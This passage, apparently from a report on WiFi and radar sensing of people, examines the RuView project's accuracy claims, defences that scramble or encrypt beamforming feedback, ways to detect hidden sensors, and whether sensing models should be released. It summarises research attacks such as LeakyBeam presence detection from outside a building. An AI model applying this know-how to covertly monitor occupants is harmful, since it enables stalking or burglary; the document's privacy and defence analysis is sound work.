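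That conclusion goes too far. Because everyone in MM-Fi stands in nearly the same place, the model may mainly learn where to draw the body from a few labeled samples. The same correction might fail when someone moves to another part of the room. It's also unclear from the card whether the calibration and test samples came from separate recordings. If they didn't, the calibration samples may have included poses almost identical to those in the test. A baseline that always drew the average calibration pose would help show how much the model learned from the signal.

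The MM-Fi model takes 114 subcarriers from each of three antenna pairs. According to the README, an ESP32 board supplies 56 subcarriers from one antenna, so a user can't connect the board directly to the model. The separate model for the board placed 3.0% of joints correctly in a test with 217 samples. Its predictions were somewhat better than random for the hips but close to random for the face, hands and feet.

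According to the README's August 2026 version, the software drew a skeleton in the centre of the picture and reported a confidence of zero instead of using this model's output. The README attributes the low accuracy to the single antenna, which provides too little spatial detail. This is plausible, but one small test can't rule out poor training as another cause.

### The retracted presence figure

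RuView used to advertise that it detected presence with 100% accuracy, but withdrew the claim in May 2026. According to its model card, the figure came from a test on an overnight recording of one sleeping person, in which 6,062 of 6,063 samples were labeled "present". A program that always answered "present" would have been 99.98% accurate on that test.

The developer retrained the model and replaced the figure with a "temporal-triplet accuracy" of 82.3%. The model turns each WiFi reading into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. The test takes three readings: a starting one, a second from within two seconds of it and a third from more than 30 seconds away. The model succeeds if the first embedding is more similar to the second than to the third. Random guessing would score 50%. Comparing the original readings directly scored 66.4%, and an untrained network scored 69.6%.

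This measures whether the model can tell that two readings were close together in time, not whether it can tell if anyone is there. A model could score well in an empty room if the readings drifted slowly as the sensor warmed up, because readings taken seconds apart would be more alike than readings taken minutes apart. Conversely, a good presence detector might score badly on a recording of one sleeping person, since it should give the same answer all night.

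The model card states that the test does not measure the accuracy of presence detection and that all the data came from one room. But the project's README still lists 82.3% as its result for presence, which a reader could easily mistake for an accuracy rate.

Old claims also remain in copies. In July 2026, another page of RuView models still advertised 100% presence accuracy, with the comment "Never misses, never false alarms". It also gave a PCK@20 of 92.9% for a pose model trained on five minutes of recordings. The August README does not include the pose result among the figures the project endorses, and says the evaluation of models trained with a camera is still to come.

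### Convincing output from a wrong model

A pose model can draw a believable skeleton without measuring anyone. In the model card for *wifi-densepose-mmfi-pose*, the example for new users feeds the model random numbers instead of a WiFi recording, and the model still returns 17 joint positions. Its output cannot indicate that the room is empty or that the signal makes no sense.

Demonstrations can mislead in the same way. One of RuView's live demonstrations combines WiFi with a webcam, and according to the README, the webcam supplies the correct pose. Another uses simulated data. Someone who watched a video of either without knowing this might credit the WiFi sensor with the result.

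RuView's *Release v1765* reports that the software processed 199 real WiFi readings and produced 182 findings, 115 of breathing and 67 of a person's presence. The release note acknowledges that the developer could not tell how many were correct because nobody had labeled the recording.

The outside assessments described here examined RuView's code and claims but did not measure its accuracy with people in a room. CNX Software found no video demonstrations on YouTube. In *Has anyone actually gotten RuView (WiFi DensePose) to work in real world?*, a home-automation forum user asked about others' experience with real hardware before setting up ten sensors. A useful test would record several homes for days, including long periods when they were empty, and compare the software's output with a reliable record of who was there.

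### What the released files add in practice

RuView's weights add little for a stalker who only wants to know whether someone is home. The README describes how to detect presence without a trained model, and LeakyBeam does the same from outside a building. RuView's ready-made software may help more, because the user doesn't have to write programs to collect and display the signal. RuView also offers AI agents that guide users through installation, calibration and training. These could reduce the skill required, although the user must still place working sensors near the target.

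For pose estimation, the weights are most useful to someone who can calibrate the model with a camera in the room. A stranger outside would have to use the model without calibration, and on MM-Fi the uncalibrated model gets about nine in ten joints wrong.

The project also lacks a working way to identify people. In the developer's test, the WiFi measurements of two people's heartbeat and breathing were too similar to tell the two people apart. The README describes identification as experimental and does not claim that the system can name anyone.

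Publishing the code let outsiders find the random numbers and challenge the developer's claims. Publishing weights without suitable test recordings is less helpful, because users can run the model but can't easily check its accuracy. To do that, they need labeled recordings from rooms the developer did not use, and collecting those takes far more work than downloading the model.

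## Scrambling or hiding the signal

A defence against WiFi sensing should make channel measurements useless to a stranger but keep them accurate enough for the network. Engineers have proposed changes to the transmitter, the room, the user's device and the WiFi standard. The defence with the best test results changes the access point. It reduced the LeakyBeam attack's accuracy at detecting occupants from 89.7% to about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It does not protect people from whoever controls the access point.

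### Distorting the training signal

If a transmitter secretly alters the training signal from which a receiver calculates CSI, the alteration looks like an effect of the room. Multiplying a subcarrier by a factor D makes the receiver measure HD instead of the true channel H. The connection still works if the transmitter alters the rest of the packet in the same way, because the receiver then corrects for H and D together. If D changes at random from packet to packet, the CSI that a listener measures fluctuates even when nobody moves.

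Todt and colleagues reviewed defences that add randomness to the training signal, most of which aim to stop CSI from revealing a person's location. These defences made sensing much less accurate, but Todt and colleagues expect them to reduce the network's bandwidth. For example, halving a subcarrier's amplitude leaves it with a quarter of its power, which reduces how much data it can carry reliably. The prototypes also ran on software-defined radios rather than ordinary WiFi equipment.

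A listener with two antennas may be able to cancel the distortion, D. If one antenna measures H₁D and the other H₂D, dividing the first reading by the second removes D. This is harder when the transmitter randomly mixes the signals of several antennas.

### Adding false reflections to the room

A neighbour's router can expose a household that cannot reprogram it. Defences in the room avoid this problem because they change the signal after it leaves the transmitter.

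Xiao and colleagues describe two types of system for scrambling the signal. PhyCloak (2016) and Aegis (2018) use a full-duplex radio, which receives and transmits at the same time, so it can repeat a passing signal with random changes. IRShield and RF-Protect (both 2022) use reflecting surfaces, panels whose reflection can be adjusted electronically. Todt and colleagues also list AntiSense (2022) among the systems that repeat the signal with added noise. All five add a signal path that varies for reasons unrelated to people.

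A panel that adds a reflection would hide breathing better by imitating human movement than by flickering at random. In the earlier example, the steady signal has strength 1 and a breath moves the total between about 1.05 and 0.95. If the panel adds a reflection of strength 0.3 with a new random phase for every reading, the breath disappears in a plot of the raw signal. But random changes spread over all frequencies, while steady breathing concentrates at one. In 300 readings, or 30 seconds at ten a second, the panel would contribute only about 0.02 at any single frequency, less than half of the breath's 0.05.

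Todt and colleagues are unsure whether these defences work against BFI, because the compression might remove some of the added noise. If enough noise remains to hide people, it may also make the access point aim its beam badly and lose packets. The access point cannot correct for the panel because it has no information about how the panel is changing. If the panel changes 50 times a second and reports arrive ten times a second, each report is out of date within 20 milliseconds.

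Another proposal places a decoy access point in the home to send extra packets. Xiao and colleagues warn that a listener might recognise the decoy's packets, because they come from a different place and so have different channel characteristics.

### A scramble that the access point can undo

Xiao and colleagues designed a defence against their own attack. The access point alters the training signal it sends when requesting feedback, and stores the alteration so that it can correct the reply.

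As a simplified example, suppose a single angle describes the best way to drive two antennas. The true angle is 40 degrees, and it changes to 43 when somebody moves. The access point secretly rotates its training signal by 70 degrees for the first measurement and 15 for the second, so the device reports −30 and 28 degrees. A listener sees a jump of 58 degrees, nearly all of it caused by the rotations. The access point adds 70 and 15 back to recover 40 and 43.

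With more antennas, the rotation becomes a matrix Q, which mixes the antennas' signals without changing their total power. The device measures HQ instead of H. Since H = UΣV†, it follows that

HQ = UΣ(Q†V)†.

The device therefore reports Q†V, and the access point multiplies this by Q to get V. Because Q changes with every report, the random changes hide the variation that LeakyBeam is designed to detect. The paper proves that if the access point picks Q uniformly at random from the possible matrices, the scrambled matrix does not help a listener guess V.

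The defence reduced LeakyBeam's accuracy to about 51% across all eight access points. At exactly 50%, LeakyBeam's verdict would give a burglar no information. If a home is empty 40% of the time, an "empty" verdict would then be right 40% of the time, compared with 79% without the defence.

The researchers measured the loss in network performance only in simulations. The table gives the speed in megabits per second for an access point with four antennas and a device with two. The signal-to-noise ratio is the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

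| Signal-to-noise ratio | No beamforming | Standard beamforming | Beamforming with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20.7 dB | 14.36 | 309.49 | 309.38 |
| 22.7 dB | 278.95 | 310.04 | 310.05 |
| 24.7 dB | 310.07 | 310.08 | 310.08 |

At the lowest signal quality, the share of packets with errors rose from 0.19% to 0.23%. A small loss is possible because the device rounds the scrambled angles, so the access point doesn't recover exactly the same values as before. Simulations with two faster ways of encoding data gave similar results.

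Todt and colleagues suggest abandoning beamforming entirely if the WiFi standard doesn't add effective privacy protection. The simulation results in the table show that this would barely affect a device with a strong signal but would nearly cut off one with a weaker signal.

The scrambling defence requires no changes to phones or laptops, and the WiFi standard already allows an access point to mix its antennas' signals in this way. Updating the access point might therefore be enough to protect every device in a home, including old ones. But the paper does not state whether the eight access points ran modified software or the researchers scrambled the reports after recording them. The speeds are also simulated, so they still need to be confirmed in a trial on a working network.

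The scramble also leaves the average signal-to-noise ratio of each data stream exposed in each report. This average depends on Σ, which Q does not change, so a person who blocks a strong path could still affect it. The average is much less detailed than V, and LeakyBeam failed even though it uses the average in its calculations, but the researchers did not test an attack designed to use the average alone.

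The defence also doesn't scramble ordinary data packets, so a listener can still measure CSI from them. One CSI method did no better than chance when the listener was 5 m outside the building, so this gap is less useful to a stranger in the street than to an attacker who has taken over a suitable device indoors.

### Sending feedback less often

Access points could also request BFI less often. Todt and colleagues tested this on BFId, their system for identifying people. They removed reports at regular intervals from each recorded walk and retrained the network. Accuracy fell only slightly, and they concluded that the measure would be ineffective.

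Two likely reasons are that removing half of the roughly 40 reports from a four-second walk still leaves one every fifth of a second, or several per stride, and that the network also receives the time between reports, so it can still estimate walking speed.

The result may also depend on training and testing with data from a single visit. If the network relied partly on people's shoes or clothes, those details would still be present in every remaining report.

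Presence detection also works with less frequent reports. When Xiao and colleagues thinned out their recordings from nine reports a second, LeakyBeam's accuracy stayed above 92% at rates over five a second and declined at lower rates. Hiding breathing would require sending fewer than two reports per breath. At 15 breaths a minute, that means less than one report every two seconds. The access point would then often aim its beam using old measurements, which is worst when people are moving.

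Existing access points request more feedback when the channel changes. In the study, a moving person therefore increased the rate of feedback reports by about 2.3 a second on average.

Reducing the number of CSI readings is harder still. Every packet provides one, so the network would have to send fewer packets.

### Random rounding in the user's device

A phone or laptop could protect its feedback before sending it. Seif (2025), in *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback*, proposes rounding the angles in the feedback partly at random. The feedback keeps its standard structure, so an ordinary access point should be able to read it.

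The method is based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the input. For any two inputs x and x′ that the method is meant to make hard to tell apart, and any output y,

P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′).

A smaller ε means more randomness and stronger privacy. If x is the channel with somebody at home and x′ is the channel without them, then with an ε of 0.1, one report can change a listener's estimated odds that the person is home by a factor of at most 1.105.

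Seif reports strong privacy and little loss of beamforming performance in numerical simulations. The simulations don't establish how well the method would stop LeakyBeam or BFId in a real building. Long recordings are especially hard to protect against, because in the worst case the values of ε add up. With an ε of 0.1 per report, 300 reports would total 30, and e³⁰ is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. The actual leak could be much smaller, but someone may stay at home for hours, which gives a listener thousands of reports to combine.

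Another possible defense is to send fake reports, but Xiao and colleagues found problems with this too. If the phone sends them, the access point may use a fake one to aim its beam. If the access point sends them, a listener might be able to tell them from the phone's real ones by their channel characteristics.

### Encrypting the feedback

Encrypting BFI would prevent strangers from reading it. Todt and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this would require a change to the WiFi standard and could make devices incompatible, because the phone and the access point must handle the reports the same way. Xiao and colleagues add that billions of existing devices would need new firmware, and that encryption could burden devices with little computing power. An older amendment, 802.11w, can encrypt some of the messages that manage a connection, but many household devices don't support it.

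IEEE, the organisation that publishes the WiFi standards, has since added a privacy amendment called 802.11bi, released on 23 October 2026. The working group acknowledges on its IEEE page that following the existing standard "does not sufficiently protect users" from tracking and profiling.

Drafts of the amendment included encrypted feedback. *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames* (Huang, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) quoted a requirement for an "optional protected version" of the messages that carry this feedback. In March 2025, *11bi D1.0 editorial comments*, by the amendment's technical editor (Huang, 2025), described encryption of the feedback as one of the amendment's features.

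Encrypting the feedback quickly enough was difficult, as it had been when earlier standards left it unencrypted. In *TX Capablities of Robust Beamforming*, Apple engineers Kneckt and Sun (2025) explain that in some exchanges a device must reply after a single short gap, which lasts 16 microseconds at 5 GHz. In others, the access point sends an extra packet to request the report, so the device has two gaps plus the duration of that packet to prepare and encrypt its reply. Some devices may be able to encrypt the report only in the slower exchange.

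Kneckt and Sun proposed letting each device declare which exchanges it could encrypt. A device that could encrypt only the slower type would use only that type. Once the device and the access point had agreed on protection, the access point would discard unencrypted reports. But if either didn't support encryption, the device would send its reports unprotected, as before. The proposal left both of the device's encryption settings off by default.

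If the published amendment kept encryption optional, most homes could remain exposed for years. Suppose 80% of the devices that send BFI support encryption, and each home has five such devices chosen at random. All five would support it in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of homes, so about two-thirds would have at least one device sending readable reports. The access point must also support encryption.

Encryption also hides only the contents of a report. Since access points request more feedback when somebody moves, a listener might detect movement by counting encrypted reports. This would be much less reliable than reading them, because the rate also depends on what people do online. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the rate averaged 8.1 reports a second during music streaming and 13.4 when a device was using cloud services.

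The amendment may make identification harder in another way. The working group began with the problem of devices that change their network addresses to avoid tracking, and the draft included a method of making messages anonymous. In Todt and colleagues' protest example, a phone's address is used to label recordings of its owner, which is harder if the address keeps changing.

### The WiFi sensing standard

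The similarly named 802.11bf, the sensing amendment, is meant for uses such as detecting whether someone is present, according to Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues in *IEEE 802.11bf*. IEEE published it on 26 September 2025, and its catalogue entry lists it as active (IEEE, 2025), although a paper Todt and colleagues presented that October still called it a planned standard. It covers unlicensed frequencies between 1 and 7.125 GHz, which include ordinary WiFi, and those above 45 GHz, which include millimetre-wave WiFi.

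An early framework for the amendment, from IEEE (2022), called for both public and protected versions of the messages that set up a measurement and report its result. If the final text kept the protected versions, Todt and colleagues' complaint that 802.11bf has no privacy protections is somewhat overstated. Protected messages would stop a stranger from reading the results of somebody else's sensing system, but they would not give the people in the room any say in whether the system measures them, which is closer to the researchers' concern.

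Protecting these messages would also not protect the older beamforming exchange, so a stranger could still record BFI from it wherever devices sent the reports unencrypted.

### Defences against radar

Changes to WiFi don't prevent sensing by radar. A defence against radar has to block its waves or alter their echoes, and metal or thick concrete doesn't help if the radar is in the same room.

A reflecting surface can add false echoes. According to Xiao and colleagues, IRShield and RF-Protect are meant to work against both passive listeners and attackers who transmit. Because a radar calculates distance from an echo's frequency, a device that shifts the frequency also changes the reflector's apparent distance. In the earlier example, where a 2 MHz difference meant a distance of 3 m, an extra 1 MHz would make a reflector appear 1.5 m further away. False echoes that moved like people could make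 it hard to tell where the real person was, or how many people were there.

Other defences protect particular information, such as the heartbeat in *PrivyWave*. *mmFHE* processes radar data in encrypted form, so a company could analyse a patient's data without being able to read it. This does not protect a person from the radar's owner, who can choose not to encrypt the recordings.

### When the network's owner is the threat

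The network's owner can get around most of these defences. In Xiao and colleagues' defence, the access point has to know Q to undo the scramble, so whoever controls its software can recover the true measurements. Encrypted feedback has the same weakness, because the access point holds the key. An owner who controls the equipment can also switch off distortion of the training signal or request feedback more often.

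This is an advantage when the owner is the person who needs protection. An internet provider could protect its customers from strangers and still offer them motion detection, and someone who relied on WiFi to detect falls could keep using it. *Let It Beam*, by Alghisi, Perin and colleagues (2025), also aims for selective protection, using beamforming to control access to CSI. MIMOCrypt, which Xiao and colleagues mention, encrypts CSI so that only devices with the right key can use it, but every device needs software to handle the keys.

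Random rounding is different because it runs on the user's own phone or laptop. A guest could use it without asking the host, and the access point would receive only the randomised report. Accurate reports from the host's television or any other device would still expose the guest. The access point could also measure CSI directly from the packets the guest's phone sends.

A reflecting panel doesn't need the owner's cooperation either. A tenant could use one against a landlord who controlled the building's WiFi, although it might slow the tenant's own connection and disable a sensor they wanted. It would be less useful against an abusive partner in the same home, who could see the panel and remove it.

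## Detecting that sensing is taking place

Whether anyone can detect a sensor depends mainly on whether it transmits. A radar must transmit, and researchers have reliably detected radars from 20 m away. A WiFi receiver that only listens adds nothing to the network's traffic, so network monitoring software cannot find it. Its electronics leak a faint signal, but in tests with ordinary WiFi cards the detector had to be within 1 m. If the sensor is the household's own router, the evidence is in its settings and firmware and in the provider's disclosures.

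| Sensor | Possible trace | Detection range in tests | What the searcher needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Millimetre-wave radar | Its own signal | 20 m, with no misses | A second radar with special software |
| WiFi device that provokes replies | Empty packets from an unknown sender | Not tested | A WiFi card that can record traffic |
| Software-defined radio that only listens | Leakage from its electronics | 5 m | A software-defined radio with several antennas |
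| WiFi card that only listens | The same leakage, but much weaker | 1 m | The same |
| The network's own router | Settings, firmware and disclosures | Not applicable | Access to the account |

### Receivers that only listen

A LeakyBeam listener never joins the network, so the access point has no record of it. Xiao and colleagues consider it much harder to notice than attacks that send their own packets. Even finding the equipment might not show that sensing is taking place, since it may just be an ordinary laptop.

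Still, a receiver emits a faint signal, because it generates a steady wave to tune in to a channel, and a little of this wave escapes through the antenna. *On the Detection of Passive Eavesdroppers in the MIMO Wiretap Channel* (Mukherjee and Swindlehurst, 2013) proposed using this leakage to find eavesdroppers and tested the idea numerically. *Ghostbuster* (Chaman, Wang and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated a working detector.

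The leakage is weaker than the background noise, and other devices' transmissions can be a thousand to a hundred thousand times stronger. Ghostbuster combines up to 1.25 seconds of signal, so that the leakage, which is a steady wave, builds up while the noise averages out. It also compares the signals at several antennas to cancel the other transmissions. In an office building, it detected software-defined radios up to 5 m away with more than 95% accuracy. Ordinary WiFi cards leak much less, and at 1 m it detected them with 89 to 94% accuracy, depending on the measure. It reported a card in about 5% of tests when none was there, and missed the card in about 7% of tests with a single card.

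This range is far too short to find a LeakyBeam listener 20 m away. The leakage at 20 m is 400 times weaker than at 1 m, even without a wall. According to Chaman and colleagues, listening K times longer improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 log₁₀(K) decibels. Making up the difference would therefore take a recording 400 times as long as their 1.25 seconds, or more than eight minutes. Their computer took 30 seconds to process 1.25 seconds of signal, so at that rate the longer recording would take over three hours. The leaked wave would also have to keep a steady frequency throughout the recording.

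Ghostbuster also cannot distinguish an eavesdropper from a legitimate receiver. It only counts receivers, so the searcher has to know how many there should be. When Chaman and colleagues tested it on software-defined radios, the count was right 98% of the time with none present and 90% with four. Comcast's customers have 36 devices on average, so one extra receiver would be very hard to notice. The researchers consider the system more useful for secure facilities that control how many radios are inside.

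Shen and Huang's *EarFisher* (2021) distinguishes eavesdroppers from other receivers by sending bait packets and picking up the faint radio emissions of nearby computers' memory. An eavesdropper's computer processes packets meant for others, so its memory becomes busier when the bait arrives. A summary by Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, also titled *EarFisher*, lists the equipment as two cooperating wireless devices and a software-defined radio, and says the system would flag any software-defined radio that takes in the signal, whatever its owner is using it for. EarFisher might also detect a laptop running LeakyBeam, but Shen and Huang could not test this because they published four years before that attack.

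### WiFi sensors that create traffic

A sensor that provokes replies is, in principle, easier to notice than one that only listens. *WiFi Physical Layer Stays Awake and Responds When it Should Not* (Abedi, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that WiFi devices acknowledge packets from outside their network, as did all 5,328 devices tested during a drive around a city. A stranger can therefore send fake packets to somebody's phone or laptop and measure CSI from the replies.

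This method estimated a person's breathing rate with over 99% accuracy when the person was within 60 cm of the device. Accuracy fell to 80% at 1.4 m, and the method failed beyond that. The distance to the attacker mattered less, and the method worked from another building about 20 m away.

Some access points noticed the fake packets and told the sender to disconnect, but they still acknowledged the packets, even after the researchers had blocked the sender's address. This happens because a device has to acknowledge a packet within 10 or 16 microseconds, depending on the frequency band, while decrypting it to check that it is genuine takes 200 to 700 microseconds.

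An access point that detects such packets could alert its owner. A laptop recording WiFi traffic could also reveal a steady stream of empty packets from a device outside the network. But Abedi and colleagues did not build or test a detector, and published work on recognising WiFi sensing from its traffic seems scarce.

Sensing may also produce little traffic. Ten packets a second are enough to measure breathing, whereas a video stream of 5 megabits a second takes about 400 full-sized packets a second. Ordinary devices also send empty packets, for example when they wake from power-saving mode. A detector would therefore have to check which device sent the packets and how regularly they arrived, and nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise.

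Sensing under the 802.11bf amendment creates traffic by design. *When Next-Gen Sensing Meets Legacy Wi-Fi* (2025) describes sessions in which one device starts a measurement and another responds. Someone who recorded the exchange could learn that a measurement had taken place, but the devices that made it may not be the ones that use the result, because the amendment lets a device obtain measurements without sending or receiving the training signal itself. The observer also couldn't tell from the exchange whether the software was looking for an intruder or measuring someone's breathing. According to *Wi-Fi* (2025), an overview of the technology's development, the amendment standardises the format of the measurements but leaves the analysis to manufacturers.

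A router that senses people with the older beamforming exchange may produce no unusual traffic, because most ordinary access points already request enough reports for LeakyBeam to work. Looking for unusually frequent measurements would therefore reveal only sensors that need more detail, such as those that track quick gestures.

### Finding a radar with another radar

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Radar²*, used a commercial radar to detect other radars, with its transmitter switched off so that it would not be detected itself. A radar normally compares incoming signals with its own chirp and filters out those at very different frequencies, so it misses most signals from other radars. The researchers instead swept the detector's internal signal through the whole band. A peak appears when its frequency matches that of another radar.

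A neural network then checks whether the signal comes from a radar or from WiGig, a fast type of WiFi that uses the same frequencies. The user can locate the radar by measuring the signal's direction from at least two places.

In a corridor, the system detected the radar in every test at distances up to 20 m, and in 85% of tests at 25 m. It also detected every radar when people walked around and sometimes blocked the view. Its estimate of a radar's position was within 26 cm in 90% of measurements. With two radars running at once, it detected both in 94% of tests and one in the rest.

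The detector has an advantage over the radar because it receives the signal directly, while the radar relies on a much weaker echo. The partition in the earlier example, which cut the radar's range from 8 m to 4 m, would cut the detector's from 20 m to 10 m. A person within the radar's range should therefore usually be close enough to detect it, if the detector points the right way. Qiu and colleagues describe radars behind curtains and walls as a threat, but they report no tests with either.

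False alarms are a bigger problem for a guest. The system reported a radar in 2.6 to 4.1% of the 0.8-second checks made when none was present. If one hotel room in 1,000 had a hidden radar, checking every room once would find it and raise about 33 false alarms. The false alarms come partly from random noise, so repeating the check should help. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce their rate to about one in 28,000.

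Correctly detecting that a device is sensing people doesn't prove that anyone is spying. Google's Nest Hub uses radar to track the breathing of whoever sleeps closest to it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Wi-Fi sensing became usable tech* (2024). A guest who found one by the bed could not tell from its radar signal whether the host was looking at the data.

Qiu and colleagues built their detector from development boards and their own software, so it is a laboratory prototype that a guest can't buy. A spectrum analyser, which measures signal strength at each frequency, can also detect millimetre waves, but Qiu's team considers suitable ones too expensive for everyday use. An analyser alone doesn't reveal where the radar is, either.

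### What a tenant or guest could check

If the router is the sensor, a tenant with their own internet account can look for a motion-sensing feature in the provider's app. A guest usually can't see the host's account. They can look up whether the router model supports sensing, but they have to ask the host whether it is turned on. Smart bulbs can also act as sensors, as in the large deployment described earlier, so the router may not be the only device to check.

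Even the account holder has to trust the company's description. According to Kaspersky's *Is your printer informing on you to the police?*, the router's firmware analyses the signal, and a cloud service passes the results to the customer's phone. An expert would have to examine the firmware to check this independently, and an update could change the firmware the next day. *Towards Lawful ISAC in Cellular Networks* (2026) notes that 802.11bf devices process sensing data locally, but that the standard does not specify where they may send the results, which customers can learn only from the provider.

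In future, a phone that takes part in an 802.11bf measurement could display a warning, much as phones already indicate when the camera is on. This wouldn't alert a guest to measurements between the host's own devices.

*Toward Integrated Sensing and Communications in IEEE 802.11bf Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) proposes letting people opt out of sensing. But to ignore the people who opt out, including guests, the system would first have to learn to identify them reliably.

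*I Always Feel Like Somebody's Sensing Me!* (Singh, Garcia et al., 2020) presents SnoopDog, a system designed for hotel guests to find hidden devices. It looks for WiFi devices whose traffic changes when the guest moves, then tries to identify and locate them. This suits a camera that sends more data when the picture changes. It would probably miss a WiFi sensor that uploads its readings at a steady rate, and it cannot find one that only stores them.

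Sun, Givehchian and Bharadia avoid this problem in *Revealing Hidden IoT Devices through Passive Detection, Fingerprinting, and Localization* by looking for stray emissions from a device's internal clock. Their system, RFScan, detected hidden devices with about 95% accuracy and had a maximum range of 3 m. The 14 devices in the study included radio sensors, but the accuracy figures for individual devices in an office cover only cameras, a microphone and a microcontroller board.

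RFScan requires a spectrum analyser and an earlier scan of the same room without the hidden device. A homeowner could make that scan before letting in a visitor they didn't trust, but a guest can't count on doing so, because the host may have hidden a device before they arrived. According to Sun and colleagues, shop-bought detectors need no earlier scan, but the user has to switch off other electronics nearby, and the detectors can't locate what they find.

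The remaining option is to search the room by hand. This is more likely to work for a millimetre-wave radar, which needs a fairly clear path to the person, than for a WiFi receiver, which could be in the next flat or a parked car. A guest can look for unfamiliar plastic cases that face the bed or the sofa. None of these studies measured how often people find sensors this way.

### Documented misuse

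Researchers have demonstrated covert sensing of people many times, but there seems to be no widely known, confirmed case of anyone doing it with WiFi or millimetre-wave radar outside research. Xiao and colleagues "envision" nosy neighbours, burglars and spies with drones, but cite no case of any of them using BFI. Press coverage also relies mainly on laboratory work. For example, TechRadar's *Your Wi-Fi router could identify you without a camera, phone, or permission*, from August 2026, reports the BFId experiment.

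How much this lack of cases proves depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. Suppose there have been n cases, and each had an independent chance d of becoming public. The chance that none did is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

The lack of known cases is some evidence against the widespread use of hidden radars, but almost none against passive listening. A victim may find a radar hidden in a room. If each case had a 5% chance of being discovered and made public, 100 cases would all stay secret less than 1% of the time. Passive collection leaves nothing in the home to find. If only one case in 10,000 became public, even 1,000 cases would all stay secret about 90% of the time. These probabilities are only illustrations.

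Police could still discover passive listening, for example by finding recordings on a suspect's laptop or hearing about it from an accomplice. But a family whose house is burgled while they are out has no particular reason to suspect WiFi sensing, and without that suspicion the police may not look for recordings.

Misuse of a commercial motion-sensing service should be easier to prove, because the provider may log motion events. But a court or a women's shelter might record such a case as stalking or domestic abuse without mentioning the router, so it would not appear in a search for WiFi sensing.

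Another possible reason for the lack of reported cases is that criminals have easier methods, such as ringing the doorbell or hiding a location tracker. The lack of reports is consistent with both this explanation and undetected use. Examining equipment seized from burglars and stalkers would reveal more than waiting for complaints, because victims would have had nothing to notice.

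## Whether release rules should differ from those for language models

In 2026, two companies limited the use of their language models for hacking. Anthropic, an American company, offers one model under two sets of access terms. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed hacking material from a model's training data before publishing the weights. Neither method transfers well to WiFi and radar models, because a sensing model cannot detect a harmful request and is often small enough for a university to train in a day. Restrictions are easier to justify for recordings of people, and for any future model that can recognise strangers across different places and days.

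### Four positions on release

A developer could publish all of its code, weights and recordings. RuView comes closest to this in practice, but the general argument for full release has to be pieced together from other debates. The main strength of that argument is that outsiders can check what they can download, as they did when they found random numbers in RuView's code. A tenant could also use an open model to learn what their own router's signal reveals, and a carer could run one at home without sending recordings to a company. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's similar argument that open language models help more organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

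Another option is to publish the code but restrict recordings of people and models that identify them. Todt and colleagues do this with the BFId recordings, which they share only with researchers who apply. Their argument concerns recordings, and extending it to trained identity models would need further justification. Unlike code, a recording contains information about a particular person, who cannot change their gait as they would a stolen password, and nobody can take the recording back once strangers have copied it.

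A more cautious developer would delay release until defences exist. No one in radio sensing seems to argue prominently for this. The nearest parallel is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave organisations that protect critical software access to its Mythos models before offering them more widely. The best argument for waiting is that a developer who delays can still release the model at any time, but cannot take it back afterwards. Todt and colleagues call defences the most crucial area for future research, but they published their attack without waiting for a defence.

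Lawmakers could instead regulate how people use sensing and leave the models unregulated. The European Union's AI Act partly follows this approach. The main argument for regulating use is that a carer could use a model to detect a fall, and a stalker could use the same model to learn when someone gets up at night. A law can require consent, which a model cannot check.

### Marginal risk for presence, pose and identity

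Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds. Suppose 100 people in a city can already detect when a neighbour is home, and a free tool lets 50 more do so. The marginal risk comes only from those 50. If 30 of them would otherwise have learned the same thing with a hidden location tracker, it comes only from the other 20. A full assessment must also subtract any harm that the release prevents, for example by helping engineers build a defence sooner.

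For presence detection, ready-made software adds more risk than model weights do, because LeakyBeam detects people without a trained model. Developers can reduce this risk without withholding a model, by leaving out functions that the software doesn't need. For example, a carer's system needs to read only the sensors in the patient's home, so its software could omit any function for recording other households' networks. A skilled programmer could put the function back, but could probably have written it anyway.

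Published weights for pose models mainly help someone who can calibrate the model in the room, such as a landlord or a partner. But withholding the weights would delay such a person only by the time needed to train a replacement, which for UniCSI is less than a day on one graphics processor, using public datasets.

*AM-FM* is an exception because an outsider could not easily rebuild it without Zhu and colleagues' private recordings. Publishing its weights would therefore materially help both carers and spies. Its pretraining also helped it tell six residents apart with few labelled examples. Zhu and colleagues would thus have more reason than most developers to test for misuse before releasing the weights.

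Publishing BFId's identification network would put the public at almost no risk. The network has one output for each of the 161 people it was trained on, so if someone ran it outside a café, it would match every customer to one of those volunteers from Karlsruhe. The risk to the volunteers could be slightly higher, but the network hardly recognised even them on a later visit.

A re-identification model would be more dangerous if it worked, because it could compare two walks by people who were not in its training data. Suppose a future model recognises someone in a different café weeks later 80% of the time, and wrongly matches 0.01% of strangers. If the target and 10,000 strangers walk past, the observer can expect 0.8 correct alerts and one false one. About 44% of alerts would be right, compared with about 2% in the earlier example, where the false match rate was 0.5%. An observer could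 use alerts that accurate to decide whom to follow or question.

It would therefore be sensible to withhold an identity model once it succeeds on people absent from its training data, recorded on another day and in another room, in a test that also includes strangers. None of the WiFi systems described so far has passed such a test. If one did, withholding its weights would delay misuse only if other groups couldn't train an equivalent. They would most need recordings of many people over many days, which is a reason to be more careful with recordings than with today's weights.

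### Differences from language models

| | Language models | Sensing models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Nearly 3 trillion parameters for Moonshot's Kimi K3 | From a few kilobytes to tens of millions of parameters |
| Input | Requests in words, which may reveal the user's purpose | Measurements, which look the same whatever the purpose |
| Where the largest models run | Usually on a company's servers | On an ordinary computer |
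| Range of uses | Very broad | One or a few tasks |
| Local data | Seldom needed | Usually needed for good results |
| Distance from the victim | Any | Within radio range, or through a device that is |
| Defences | A company can update a hosted model within weeks | Old routers and phones stay in use for years |

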